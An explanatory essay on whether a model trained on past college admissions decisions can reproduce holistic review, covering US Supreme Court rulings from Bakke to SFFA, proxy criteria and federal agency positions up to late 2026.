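# Can a Learned Model Exercise Holistic Judgment That the Law Forbids Writing Down as Weights?

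## What does it mean to learn holistic judgment from past decisions?

In holistic review, reviewers judge each applicant from the whole file, with no fixed formula for combining its parts. Selective colleges in the United States use it to admit undergraduates. From 2003 to 2023, American law allowed a university to consider race in a holistic review but not to award a fixed number of points for it. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that permission in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), and colleges may no longer give race as such any weight, written or unwritten.

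An imitation model predicts the decisions or ratings human reviewers would give. Its developers supply old files and decisions instead of telling it what to value, so it may pick up a preference that nobody at the college wrote down. That preference may concern a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex whose use in decisions the law restricts. Colleges already use artificial intelligence to sort and evaluate applicants, as Carapezza reported in *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work* (2026).

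Most American colleges accept most of the people who apply. *College Admissions* (Klasik, 2025) reports that the three most competitive categories in a standard ranking account for 21% of colleges and 11% of enrollments. Nearly all of these selective colleges use some form of holistic review, though they weigh its elements differently.

### How a selective college reads a file

Harvard's admissions process is unusually well documented because a lawsuit forced the college to describe it under oath, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) set out the steps in its findings. A complete file held test scores, transcripts, a list of activities, a personal statement, other essays, letters from teachers and a guidance counselor, facts about the family and, for most applicants, a report from an alumni interview. Harvard could not select on grades alone, because admitting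 every applicant with a perfect grade average would have required it to expand its class by about 400% and reject everyone else.

An admissions officer responsible for the applicant's high school read the file first. The officer rated the applicant's academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities, the strength of each recommendation, and the application overall, mostly on a scale from 1 (best) to 4. Files that merited another look went to a second reader, usually the senior officer for that region. A regional subcommittee then discussed the stronger candidates, with the first reader as their advocate, and sent recommendations to the full committee of forty, which decided by majority vote. The committee usually approved more people than the roughly 1,600 places allowed, so it ended with a round of cuts, which the office called the "lop", and an applicant's admission therefore depended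 partly on who else had been approved.

The ratings look like the beginnings of a formula, but court documents differ on what the overall rating is. The summary accompanying the 2023 ruling describes it as a composite of the other five. The trial court, which had heard the readers testify, called it the officer's impression of the application in light of all the available information, and found that no formula decided who got in. Harvard conceded in its handbook for interviewers that deciding how much weight to give elements of character would "require discretion and judiciousness".

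Dartmouth uses a similar process with a smaller committee. In Dartmouth's podcast episode *Inside the Admissions Selection Committee*, dean of admissions Lee Coffin explains that the first reader mainly documents the file and condenses it into a short narrative. Colleagues who have not read the file hear the narrative aloud, and ten or twelve of them vote. When people ask Coffin what counts, he answers "it depends". By the time the committee hears a file, academic preparation is rarely in dispute, and the committee debates qualities such as curiosity or kindness and what the class still lacks.

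Holistic review also means different things to different reviewers. *What are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review* (Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 311 admissions officers at 174 selective colleges, and nearly 95% said they used holistic review. Half took it to mean reading every part of the file, 29% took it to mean judging achievements in the context of the applicant's family and school, and 19% took it to mean getting to know the whole person. In a simulated admissions exercise, officers with the contextual view were disproportionately likely to admit a low-income applicant. A college's past decisions may thus mix several kinds of judgment, and a model trained on them has only the mixture to learn from.

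A points system, a written rule that adds a fixed number of points for each attribute and decides mainly by the total, removes most of this variation. The University of Michigan used one for undergraduate admissions, with a maximum of 150 points. According to Infoplease's *The Supreme Court*, applicants with 100 or more points were admitted, and those in lower bands were postponed or rejected. Applicants earned points for grades, test scores, the quality of their high school, state residency, family ties to the university and the essay. Members of underrepresented minority groups received an automatic 20 points, a feature the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Under such a rule, anyone can see from the form how much an attribute counts, which nobody can learn from a committee's vote.

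### Where the method came from

Universities originally adopted holistic review partly for the freedom it gives reviewers. The earliest American colleges admitted students almost entirely on academic grounds, including command of classical languages. By the 1920s, academic criteria were bringing growing numbers of Jewish students to Harvard, Yale and Princeton, and all three adopted a form of review that let them turn away applicants with excellent records. *Assessing Admissions* (2006), Harvard Magazine's review of Jerome Karabel's history of admissions at the three universities, reports his view that discretionary review became an established practice in that decade. Judgments of "character" and "personality" favored the established Protestant families that had long sent students to the colleges.

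Holistic review, once a device for exclusion, later came to be regarded as a safeguard against the bias of any single measure, an irony that Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2020) note in *AI and Holistic Review*. Critics of standardized tests argued that scores tracked family income, and in 2001 the president of the University of California, Richard Atkinson, proposed a broader review that took account of the applicant's school and home. Both parts of this history matter for a model that imitates past decisions, because unwritten judgment can make room for facts that a formula leaves out and can also hide a preference that decision-makers would not want to publish.

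### How a model learns from past decisions

New readers at Harvard trained on a casebook of lightly edited files from earlier years, and a senior colleague checked the first fifty or one hundred files they read. An imitation model learns from far more files of the same kind, but without any explanation of why a decision was right.

Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, give a clear example. They took 13,248 applications that a selective American university had received in 2019–20 and turned each one into a row of 1,434 entries. Some entries were numbers, such as grades. Others recorded categories, such as intended major, as yes-or-no answers, and 375 captured the words that applicants used to describe their activities and honors. These rows were the inputs. The target, meaning the answer the model had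 to predict, was the university's decision: admitted or denied. (The "denied" group included people on the waiting list and people who had withdrawn, so the target was not purely a record of the reviewers' verdicts.)

Training then consists of guessing and correcting. The model takes a row and produces a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the university admitted this person. One common measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual decision. If the university admitted an applicant to whom the model gave a 20% chance, the error is about 1.61; at 60% it would be about 0.51. Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would alter the error across many files, then adjusting each number slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the estimates come to resemble the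 decisions. Lee and colleagues instead used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. Their method also reduces the error step by step, by adding one small tree after another, each fitted to the errors that remain.

A model could score well on the applications it was trained on by memorizing them, so the researchers trained on 80% of the applications and tested on the other 2,650. To score a new file, software converts it into the same 1,434 entries, and the model applies its stored numbers or questions to produce a probability. Lee and colleagues proposed sorting applicants by this probability into ten equal pools to help officers organize their reading, but they did not propose letting the model decide.

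The model had less information about each applicant than the reviewers did. The researchers had no access to recommendation letters, transcripts or the essays written for that university, and they deliberately left out the main test scores. The model also scored each applicant separately, whereas a committee selects a class as a whole. When a decision depended on a teacher's letter, or on the class already having enough people with similar interests, the model could at best use remaining data that correlated with it.

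### Two meanings of "weight"

Engineers usually call the internal numbers of a neural network its weights. "Parameters" is a less confusing name here, because in a dispute about admissions "weight" means an attribute weight, which is how much an attribute of the applicant changes the score or the decision, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The legal argument is about attribute weights, and courts have no reason to care about the value of a single parameter for its own sake.

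In a points system the two coincide. Michigan's 20 was a number inside the rule, and it was also exactly what membership in a minority group added to every such applicant's total. In a network they come apart, because the network mixes its inputs before it produces a score. Consider a toy model with two inputs: a grade *g* between 0 and 1, and an entry *r* that is 1 for applicants from rural schools and 0 for everyone else. The model adds the two, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero:

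score = max(0, *g* + *r* − 1)

The parameter attached to *r* is 1 for everybody. But changing *r* from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 0.9 for an applicant with a grade of 0.9, and only from 0 to 0.1 for an applicant with a grade of 0.1. An inspector who read the parameter would therefore learn very little about how much a rural school raises a given applicant's score.

Real networks repeat this mixing on a much larger scale. Alvero and colleagues predicted applicants' gender and family income from their admissions essays using a network with a single layer of 150 internal units, which is tiny by current standards. They described it as "generally inscrutable apart from output statistics". A network of that shape with the 1,434 entries prepared by Lee and colleagues as input would have 215,401 parameters, and none of them has to be "points for race". Even if the file has an entry for race,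 150 parameters lead out of it, and later parameters can amplify, reverse or cancel their effects. If the file has no such entry, other entries may still carry information about race. So searching the parameters for a forbidden number can find nothing whether or not race affects the scores. Detecting an effect requires measuring the attribute weight, which needs a more exact definition than the one given above.

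### Imitating reviewers or predicting success

Imitating past decisions is only one way to build an admissions model. *When is automated decision making legitimate*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation. Software can apply a rule that people have already written, such as Michigan's points. It can reproduce people's informal judgments, as an imitation model does. Or it can predict an outcome that the institution wants, such as good college grades or graduation, and rank applicants by the prediction.

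An imitation model and an outcome model may use the same inputs, but the first predicts what reviewers decided and the second predicts a result such as graduation. In an outcome model, an attribute matters to the extent that it helps predict graduation, and the college must defend its choice of that goal. An imitation model gives attributes the importance that reviewers' decisions gave them. If reviewers favored the children of alumni, an accurate copy will too, even if those children do no better in college. An outcome model also lacks the breadth of holistic review, because it has a single target while a committee pursues many aims at once. The imitation model is the relevant case for asking whether copying can preserve judgment.

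### The argument to test

The argument is that courts allowed reviewers to exercise judgment without written weights, and that a model can copy that judgment from the reviewers' decisions. Whatever the model copies becomes a fixed function that anyone with access can query.

The files that Lee and colleagues used come from an admissions cycle in which federal law still allowed colleges to consider race. A model trained on those decisions may continue to apply a preference that has since become unlawful.

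The second step is weaker than it looks, because a model can reproduce past decisions without exercising the judgment behind them. The textbook chapter gives the example of an automated essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. Its scores may match those of human graders fairly often, since good writers tend to use such words, but it doesn't assess whether the essay is coherent or true. An admissions model could likewise match most of a committee's decisions using criteria that the committee would reject.

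The third step is the most secure, and it is where a model differs most from the people it copies. Nobody can reconvene Dartmouth's committee with the same half-filled class and ask it to vote again on an applicant who differs in one respect. But an auditor can run a trained model on the original file and on a copy with one entry changed, then repeat the test for every file in the pool. The results will be the same next year as long as nobody retrains the model.

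## Why did the courts strike down a twenty-point bonus and uphold unquantified review?

The distinction between points and judgment grew out of a case about reserved seats. In the early 1970s the medical school of the University of California at Davis admitted 100 students a year and reserved 16 of the places for disadvantaged minority applicants, whom a separate committee selected. Allan Bakke, a white applicant the school had rejected twice, sued. In the Supreme Court's *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), four justices would have upheld the program and four would have struck it down, so Justice Lewis Powell's vote decided the case. He found the reserved seats unconstitutional and ordered Davis to admit Bakke, but concluded that a university could consider race in other ways.

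At Davis, each committee member gave interviewed applicants a rating from 1 to 100, and the school added the ratings to get a "benchmark score". Bakke's second application scored 549 out of 600. Powell objected to the 16 seats for which Bakke could not compete, whatever his score.

Powell applied strict scrutiny, which requires a public body that classifies people by race to have a compelling reason and to use a classification "narrowly tailored" to that reason. *The University of Michigan Affirmative Action Cases* (2003), a Congressional Research Service briefing, explains "narrowly tailored" as doing no more than necessary. Powell rejected three of Davis's reasons, including making up for discrimination in society at large. He accepted only the educational benefit of a diverse student body, and by diversity he meant a wide range of talents and experiences, with race as one element.

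Race could therefore count as a "plus" in a particular applicant's file, as long as the applicant still competed with everyone else for the seat. Powell did not require universities to give every quality the same weight, and they could change the weights from year to year depending on who had applied and who was already in the class.

### Powell's three applicants

Powell took Harvard's admissions program as his model and quoted Harvard's illustration, in which a committee has a few places left. Applicant A is the child of a successful black physician and promises to do very well academically. Applicant B is black, grew up in a poor inner-city neighborhood with semi-literate parents, and has lower grades but has shown energy and leadership. Applicant C is white and has extraordinary artistic talent.

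The committee might prefer B if it has already admitted many black students like A and few like B, or A if the mix is reversed. C's unusual talent might give him an edge over both. The deciding qualities, in Harvard's words, are often "not dependent upon race but sometimes associated with it". Being black has no fixed value in this example, because its value depends on the rest of the applicant's life and the rest of the class.

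Powell knew that skeptics would see a flexible program as a disguised quota. According to Time's *Bakke Wins, Quotas Lose*, he conceded that such a program might be a subtler means of racial preference. But he presumed that university officials act in good faith unless someone shows otherwise. Alan Dershowitz, a law professor at Harvard, questioned whether his own university's process deserved to be a model of fairness.

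No other justice joined Powell's reasoning on diversity, yet universities across the country designed their programs around it. Lower courts disagreed about whether it bound them. One federal appeals court rejected it in a case from Texas, and another relied on it to uphold a program in the state of Washington. A third struck down the University of Georgia's bonus points because the university awarded them "mechanically" to every non-white applicant. The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in two lawsuits against the University of Michigan and decided both on June 23, 2003.

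### Three applicants and one index

The first lawsuit, *Gratz*, concerned the 150-point index used by Michigan's undergraduate college, on which a score of about 100 meant admission. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor described most of the index in a separate opinion, and the dissents and the Congressional Research Service add a few more items.

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Academic record, including up to 12 for standardized tests | up to 110 |
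| Membership in an underrepresented minority group, attendance at a disadvantaged or mainly minority high school, or recruitment for athletics (one award only) | 20 |
| Michigan residence | 10 |
| Residence in an underrepresented Michigan county | 6 |
| Personal achievement, leadership or public service | up to 5 |
| Parent who attended the university | 4 |
| Essay | up to 3 |

A hypothetical Michigan resident with 72 academic points and 10 for residency would have a total of 82, and the college would delay or postpone the decision. With the 20-point minority award, the same applicant would have 102 and be admitted. A white classmate with the same record and the highest possible leadership award, 5 points, would have 87 and still have to wait.

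The U.S. Supreme Court applied this index to Powell's applicants. A and B would each receive 20 points because they had identified themselves as African American on their forms. C would receive at most five for his art, even if his talent "rivaled that of Monet or Picasso". A and B could still have different totals, since A had better grades. But no counselor could give B more points for race because B's background was rarer in the class, or give A fewer because race had mattered less in A's life.

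Michigan replied that a committee could look beyond the points. From 1999, counselors could flag a file for an Admissions Review Committee if the applicant was academically prepared, had at least 80 points (75 for applicants from other states), and had a quality the university valued, such as unusual experiences or a high class rank. The Court considered how the three applicants would fare at this stage. A would never reach the committee, because A's points would already have been enough for admission. B might reach it, unless the 20 points had already secured B's admission. C would need at least 70 points from the rest of his file before a counselor could ordinarily flag him.

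Michigan agreed that the index determined most decisions, and the record did not show how many files the committee reviewed. O'Connor called the committee "a kind of afterthought". Six justices found the system unlawful because it denied applicants the individualized consideration that the law requires, in which a university assesses each applicant's own qualities and no attribute has an automatic effect. Title VI, a civil rights statute, applied the same limit to private universities that accepted federal money.

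### The law school's unwritten plus

Michigan's law school had about 3,500 applicants a year for about 350 places. Its written policy required officials to read everything in the file and look for many kinds of contribution. The policy also included a particular commitment to enrolling a "critical mass" of African American, Hispanic and Native American students, but gave no number. School officials described a critical mass as enough students that none would feel isolated or have to speak for their race.

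The law school did use numbers elsewhere. Officials placed applicants on a grid of college grades and test scores, and the chance of admission rose with both. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, no position on the grid guaranteed admission or ruled it out. The dean testified that race might play no part in one decision and determine another.

In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld this system by a vote of five to four. Writing for the majority, O'Connor described a "highly individualized, holistic review" and found no "mechanical, predetermined diversity 'bonuses'". She also relied on evidence that the school frequently admitted white and Asian American applicants with lower grades and scores than minority applicants it rejected, which suggested that other qualities could outweigh race.

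The unwritten preference was nevertheless large. The school's own expert testified that the school had admitted 35% of minority applicants in 2000 and would have admitted only 10% if it had ignored race. Minority students' share of the entering class would have fallen from 14.5% to 4%.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, argued that the school was matching each minority group's share of admissions to its share of applicants. African Americans made up 9.7% of applicants and 9.4% of those admitted in 1995, and 7.5% and 7.3% in 2000. He also found that the school's flexible review produced very different results for different minority groups. In 2000, twelve African Americans and twelve Hispanics applied with grade averages of at least 3.00 and test scores of 159 or 160. The school admitted all twelve African Americans and two of the Hispanics. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who accepted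 that race could be a modest factor, pointed to daily reports on the racial makeup of the incoming class. He thought officials could use them to adjust the preference while filling the last 15 to 20% of places.

O'Connor answered that officials had testified, without contradiction, that the reports never changed the weight they gave to race. Minority enrollment had also varied from 13.5% to 20.1% between 1993 and 2000, too much for a quota. She did not deny that race often decided the outcome for applicants in the middle of the applicant range, but wrote that the same was true of any plan that used race as one factor among many.

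### Which differences were about the number?

Only two of the nine justices, O'Connor and Stephen Breyer, voted both to strike down the index and to uphold the law school's review. Their votes made the distinction law. It rested on five differences between the systems, only one of which is mainly about written numbers.

| Feature | Undergraduate college | Law school | What the objection concerns |
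|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic award | Counselors added points after checking group membership | Readers considered race with the rest of the file | The way of deciding |
| Same size for all | 20 points each | Anything from no effect to a decisive one | The way of deciding |
| Decisive effect | Virtually every minimally qualified minority applicant got in | Race changed many outcomes, by the school's own estimate | The size of the effect |
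| Caps on other qualities | At most 5 points for leadership, 3 for an essay | No stated limits | The written numbers |
| Individual review | The exception, after scoring | Every file | The way of deciding |

An admissions reader who had no points sheet but automatically gave every minority applicant the same boost, regardless of the rest of the file, would pay no more attention to the individual than Michigan's counselors did. A written rule, meanwhile, could vary the boost and give more for B's circumstances than for A's. Writing the number down made the uniform treatment easy to prove but did not cause it.

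Decisive effect is the weakest of the five ways to tell the systems apart. The majority in *Gratz* objected that 20 points decided admission for nearly every minimally qualified minority applicant. But the law school's expert estimated that race accounted for most minority admissions there too. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Sydney Foster later concluded that the law school gave race more weight than the college did (Harpalani, *Secret Admissions*, 2023). They criticized the Court for offering no theory of how much weight was too much.

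The caps were written numbers that Michigan could have changed, for example by offering 40 points for exceptional art. But O'Connor objected to more than the size of the award. She argued that "predetermined point allocations" for such qualities prevented anyone from assessing an applicant's contribution individually. On that view, a higher cap would have the same fault, because the university would still have set the value before anyone opened the file. This is the closest the two rulings come to condemning written weights as such. Neither considered a formula complex enough to vary the award from file to file, as a trained model might.

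The last difference is procedural. Michigan argued that the undergraduate college received too many applications to review them as the law school did. The Court replied that administrative difficulty does not make an unconstitutional system constitutional, and cited earlier cases that had rejected "administrative convenience" as a justification for suspect classifications. Under strict scrutiny, the university had to justify its use of race by the educational benefits of diversity, and saving staff time was not one of those benefits. A college that lacked the resources to read files individually could still admit students without considering race.

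### The objection that the law rewarded concealment

Justice David Souter thought that both Michigan systems were lawful and saw little difference between them. He argued that any plan that counts race in an applicant's favor must give it some value, so the college was doing "by a numbered scale" what the law school did through holistic review. White applicants could also earn 20 points, for athletics or for attending a disadvantaged high school, and could outscore minority applicants. He thought it unfair to hold the college's candor against it, and warned against a reading of equal protection under which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball".

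Souter was right that a preference without a number is still a preference. If race raises anyone's chance of admission, it has an attribute weight. But that weight need not be the same for everyone, and Powell's example depends on its varying. Souter's comparison holds only if the law school's readers gave race roughly the same value in every file, and the dean testified that they did not.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg predicted that universities would try to maintain minority enrollment whether or not they could do so openly, and that those that could not would "resort to camouflage". Universities might encourage applicants to write about their cultural traditions, applicants might mention a grandparent's Hispanic surname, and teachers' letters might emphasize who a student was. She preferred Michigan's fully disclosed program to achieving similar results through "winks, nods, and disguises".

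The majority called these remarks extraordinary, since they seemed to assume that universities would break the law and to propose changing the Constitution to suit them. This is a fair answer to the prediction, since a court need not permit something because people may do it secretly. But it does not answer the narrower complaint that the Court had just allowed one use of race and forbidden another, and that the permitted use was harder for an outsider to measure.

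Harpalani collects the arguments of several scholars who made that complaint. David Crump argued that a point system at least confines officials' discretion and makes the preference visible. Cass Sunstein doubted that the Constitution should require a procedure that sacrifices transparency and equal treatment. Harpalani adds that if the Court had upheld the index, universities would have known that 20 points out of 150 was acceptable, whereas *Grutter* gave them and their opponents no such guide. Justice Antonin Scalia, who opposed both programs, expected the two rulings to prolong the litigation, with future plaintiffs disputing whether a university had sufficiently evaluated each applicant "as an individual."

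### Why the form might matter

The best defense of the distinction has two parts, and the first is about how the university treats the applicant. A counselor with the index needed to know only whether A and B belonged to a listed group. A reader following Harvard's example had to ask what each had done and lived through, and how that would add to the class. Even if both methods admitted the same people, the reader would have treated A and B as two different applicants.

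The second part concerns the message that the state appears to send. O'Connor had argued for years that official racial classifications stigmatize people and divide the public into racial factions. Richard Pildes and Richard Niemi, writing about one of her earlier opinions, called this an "expressive harm", which comes from the attitude a government action conveys rather than from its material results. A published table that adds 20 points for race shows everyone that race alone has a fixed worth. A review that weighs race among many other things sends a weaker message, and Paul Mishkin had argued two decades earlier that it would make minority students seem less like the recipients of special favors. On this account, obscurity is partly intended. Harpalani concludes that O'Connor saw secrecy itself as a virtue when a university used race, although the resulting message was nearly contradictory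 because a university could admit that it used race but had to obscure how.

Cristina Rodríguez attacked both parts of the defense. Under a points system, she argued, officials only have to accept the box an applicant has ticked, while individualized review has them choose among members of the same racial group by criteria connected with race, which lets the state decide what belonging to the group should mean. She thought this harmed the individual more than a uniform bonus did. She also doubted that hiding the size of a preference reduced public resentment of it. That doubt matters because the argument from public message depends on how people actually react, which neither ruling settled. The argument from treatment is more secure in principle, but it holds only where readers actually vary their judgment with the file, and the Court largely took the law school's word that they did.

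### Thomas's rejection of both systems

Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down both systems. He joined the majority in *Gratz* because he thought it applied the precedents correctly, but he would have held that the Constitution categorically forbids racial discrimination in admissions. He noted that the index was less objectionable in one respect, because it gave all the favored minority groups the same preference instead of discriminating among them.

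Justice Thomas dissented in *Grutter* from the decision to uphold the law school's program. O'Connor had written that she expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years, and Thomas replied that the Constitution "means the same thing today as it will in 300 months". If race may have no weight at all, a university gains nothing by leaving the weight unwritten. The Court reached much the same result in 2023.

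## What may an admissions reader do with race since 2023?

In *Students for Fair Admissions* (SFFA, 2023), six justices found the admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful, although both universities reviewed applicants holistically. They held that North Carolina, a public university, had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that Harvard, a private one, had violated Title VI for the same reasons.

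*Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (Anderson, 2024), a guide for Congress, groups the Court's objections into three. First, the universities' goals, such as preparing future leaders, were worthy but too vague for a court to measure. Second, neither program had an end date or a target that would show when racial preferences could stop. Third, both programs used race to the disadvantage of some applicants and relied on stereotypes. The Court reasoned that because places are limited, a preference for some applicants must count against others, and that a university may not assume that students of one race think alike.

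The demand for measurable goals is in tension with the 2003 rulings. Michigan's law school had won partly because it never put a figure on the "critical mass" of minority students it wanted. Twenty years later, the lack of a measurable goal counted against Harvard, but so did the fact that its minority admissions stayed steady from year to year, which the Court took as a sign of racial balancing. A university could not show when it would stop considering race unless it set a figure, and doing so risked creating a quota.

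The Court did not expressly overrule *Grutter*, the law school case. Justice Thomas wrote that it was overruled "for all intents and purposes", and Anderson doubts that even the law school's program would survive the new analysis. The majority declined to rule on military academies, and earlier cases still allow an institution to remedy its own past discrimination, but neither point helps an ordinary college that only wants a diverse class.

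Such a college could give race as such an unquantified attribute weight before 2023, but now it may give it none. A rejected applicant who sues now has to prove only that the weight exists, rather than argue about its size or how readers applied it. The harder disputes are about what counts as race "as such", because the Court did not tell readers to ignore everything connected with race.

### The essay passage

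In the majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that universities may still consider what applicants say about how race has affected their lives, "be it through discrimination, inspiration, or otherwise". But according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the account must be "concretely tied to a quality of character or unique ability" that the applicant would bring to the university. For example, Roberts wrote that a benefit to a student who overcame racial discrimination must reward that student's courage and determination, and that a benefit to a student whose heritage inspired him or her to lead or reach a goal must reward that student's ability to contribute.

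But Roberts added that universities may not rebuild "through application essays or other means the regime we hold unlawful today". They must treat applicants according to their experiences as individuals, not their race. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, dismissed the whole passage as an attempt to put "lipstick on a pig", because universities still could not credit race itself.

### Two hard files

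Suppose a black applicant writes that classmates at her new school called her racial slurs, that the staff did nothing, and that she spent a year persuading the school board to adopt a complaints procedure. The reader may credit her persistence and her skill in winning over adults. The reader doesn't have to pretend not to know her race, because the essay would make no sense without it. But the reader may not give her extra credit for being black.

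A reader can check this by imagining another applicant who fought just as long for a complaints procedure after classmates mocked his disability. If the reader would value both efforts equally, the credit is for persistence. Valuing hers more would require a justification in her account, such as stiffer opposition. The check is imperfect because no two essays describe the same obstacle, but it directs attention to what the applicant did.

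An applicant who writes only that he has "faced discrimination", without saying how he responded, has shown no quality that the reader can reward. A reader who raises the applicant's rating anyway is treating the sentence as a checkbox for race. A college would make the same mistake if it asked every applicant about discrimination and gave a fixed bonus to those who reported it.

The second file has no race box or essay about identity. Its only racial signal is one line in the list of activities: "Black Student Union, member, grades 10–12". The Court did not discuss such a file, so the answer has to come from its reasoning. The reader may credit three years of commitment, as they would for a chess club. If the applicant ran the Black Student Union and doubled its membership, the reader may credit leadership. The reader may not infer that the applicant is black and reward that, or assume that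 a member would bring a "black viewpoint" to class discussions, which is the stereotype the Court condemned. The inference about race might also be wrong, since students of any race can join.

The prohibition also covers giving race a negative weight. A reader who has seen many Korean culture clubs and rates the next member lower for being "typical" may be doing this.

In both files, the reader could give the same rating for a lawful reason or an unlawful one. An outsider who saw only the club president's high score could not tell whether the reader had rewarded leadership or race.

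### A colorblind rule or a narrower one

Scholars disagree about how far the ruling reaches. In *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard*, the legal scholar Charles Calleros reads it as a new requirement of race neutrality, but warns that universities might overreact by avoiding every attribute rooted in racial experience. He argues that a race-neutral reader can still value a character trait that an applicant developed through experiences inseparable from race.

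In *Affirmative Action After SFFA*, Jonathan Feingold describes the decision more narrowly, as a further restriction on a university's right to consider individual applicants' race. He emphasizes the rights universities keep, including in pursuing racial diversity. Anderson cites Peter Salib and Guha Krishnamurthi's practical argument that colleges may still be able to assemble a diverse class by relying on essays and characteristics correlated with race.

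Under each of these readings, nobody may receive credit for race alone. The readings differ on whether a college may choose its essay questions, or decide which qualities to value, in the hope of admitting more minority students. The narrow reading is weakest when it treats essays as a substitute for the old racial preference, because Roberts foresaw that use and ruled it out. A strict colorblind reading also goes too far if it requires admissions readers to skip any passage that mentions race, since the Court expressly allowed them to consider such passages. The Court did not decide whether a college may adopt a neutral criterion partly for its racial effect.

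Many colleges have a reason to try. *Is Race-Conscious Admissions Really Dead?* (Park, 2026) reports that Black students made up 5% of Princeton's first-year class in 2025, the lowest share since 1968, and lists notable falls at Amherst, Johns Hopkins, Caltech and Cornell.

### Neutral rules chosen for their racial effect

Before 2023, the Supreme Court pushed universities toward race-neutral criteria. As Anderson recounts, a university could consider race only if it proved that no nonracial approach would serve its goals about as well at a tolerable cost. Opponents of affirmative action now argue that a nonracial approach can itself be discriminatory if officials choose it to change the racial mix.

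Most of the relevant cases concern selective public high schools, often called magnet schools. Courts usually review a rule leniently if it does not mention race, but they apply strict scrutiny if officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose and it had a racial effect. A purpose is discriminatory if officials acted at least partly *because of* the harm to a racial group. Knowing that the harm would follow is not enough.

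In 2020 the school board of Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology. It reserved places for the strongest students at each middle school and told evaluators to consider circumstances such as family poverty, without showing them applicants' names or races. Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73% to about 54% in a year. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the policy 2–1.

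The court's reasoning depended on its choice of baseline. Asian American applicants' share of offers had fallen sharply from the year before, but they made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers, so the majority found that the policy had not harmed them as a group. It also found that the board had meant to widen access, not to hurt anyone. Justice Samuel Alito, who wanted the Supreme Court to take the case, objected that this baseline lets officials deliberately cut a successful group's share as long as the group still does better than average. His objection is serious, because under the majority's test a group with 50% of the applications and 90% of the offers could lose four-ninths of its places without any harm the court would recognize.

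Another appeals court upheld a Boston plan in December 2023. The city had filled most places at three selective schools by ranking students within each zip code by grades, and the share of places going to white and Asian American students fell. The judges concluded that SFFA had not changed the test for race-neutral rules. The Supreme Court declined to hear the earlier case in February 2024 and the Boston case that December, but declining a case does not mean the Court agrees with the ruling.

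A third appeals court took a different view of harm in *Chinese American Citizens Alliance of Greater New York v. Adams* (2024). New York City had a program that helped disadvantaged students enter its selective high schools. The city limited the program to students from high-poverty middle schools, which shut out some poor Asian American students. The court held that if the city acted with a discriminatory purpose, those students could sue even if Asian Americans as a whole had lost no places. It did not decide whether the city had such a purpose.

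So a college that starts to favor low-income neighborhoods cannot be sure how a court would rule. The ruling would depend largely on what its officials wrote to one another when they chose the criterion, and on whether the judges looked at group totals or at individual applicants.

### What binds colleges in late 2026

The Constitution and Title VI, as interpreted by the Supreme Court, bind colleges whatever the current administration thinks. Federal agencies can also issue regulations, which have legal force, and guidance, which mainly explains how they read the law. Education Week (2026) makes the same distinction in a report on school discipline, but notes that informal guidance can still have considerable practical influence.

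The most important recent regulatory change is the end of "disparate impact" liability in three federal agencies' Title VI rules. For decades, agencies could act against a college whose policy burdened one racial group more than others without good reason, even if nobody had intended that effect. The Justice Department ended this liability in its rules on December 10, 2025, according to the insurer United Educators. The Education Department and the Department of Health and Human Services followed on July 23, 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. Federal enforcement of Title VI now concentrates on intentional discrimination, to which the Supreme Court had already confined private Title VI suits in 2001.

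Colleges must also now report the test scores, grades and family incomes of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students, broken down by race and sex, according to *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges* (Garcia, 2026). The first round of this collection, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), went badly. *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting* (Keller, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 600 college data staff about the collection. *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* (Alonso, 2026) reports that fewer than one institution in five had all the necessary data. Even complete data would give only group totals, which could show that admitted students of one race had lower average scores but not what readers saw in the rest of each file.

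The government has also sought more detailed records from Harvard to check that the university has stopped using affirmative action. A federal judge dismissed the government's lawsuit on November 2, 2026, but allowed it to file again, according to Quinn (2026, *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed—for Now*).

### What the agencies argue

Under President Biden, the Education and Justice Departments advised colleges in August 2023 that they could value qualities such as courage or determination even when an applicant tied them to experience with race. Under President Trump, the Education Department took a stricter position. In a letter of February 14, 2025, it told institutions to stop using racial preferences and stereotypes in admissions, hiring and almost everything else. A court struck the letter down, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026. The letter is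 unenforceable, but the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the discrimination statutes still apply. Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that many schools may keep complying with the letter to avoid the administration's attention.

The Justice Department's memo of July 30, 2025 deals more directly with proxies, meaning permitted attributes that carry information about a protected one. According to Manatt's *DOJ Clarifies “Unlawful DEI”*, the department considers a neutral criterion unlawful if an institution intentionally uses it as a substitute for race. The memo's examples, listed in Law and the Workplace (2025), include recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial composition and requiring applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome. The Justice Department (2025) called the memo's recommendations "non-binding", but the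 law firm Jenner & Block, in *Back to School*, expected the Education Department to turn the memo's approach into a regulation.

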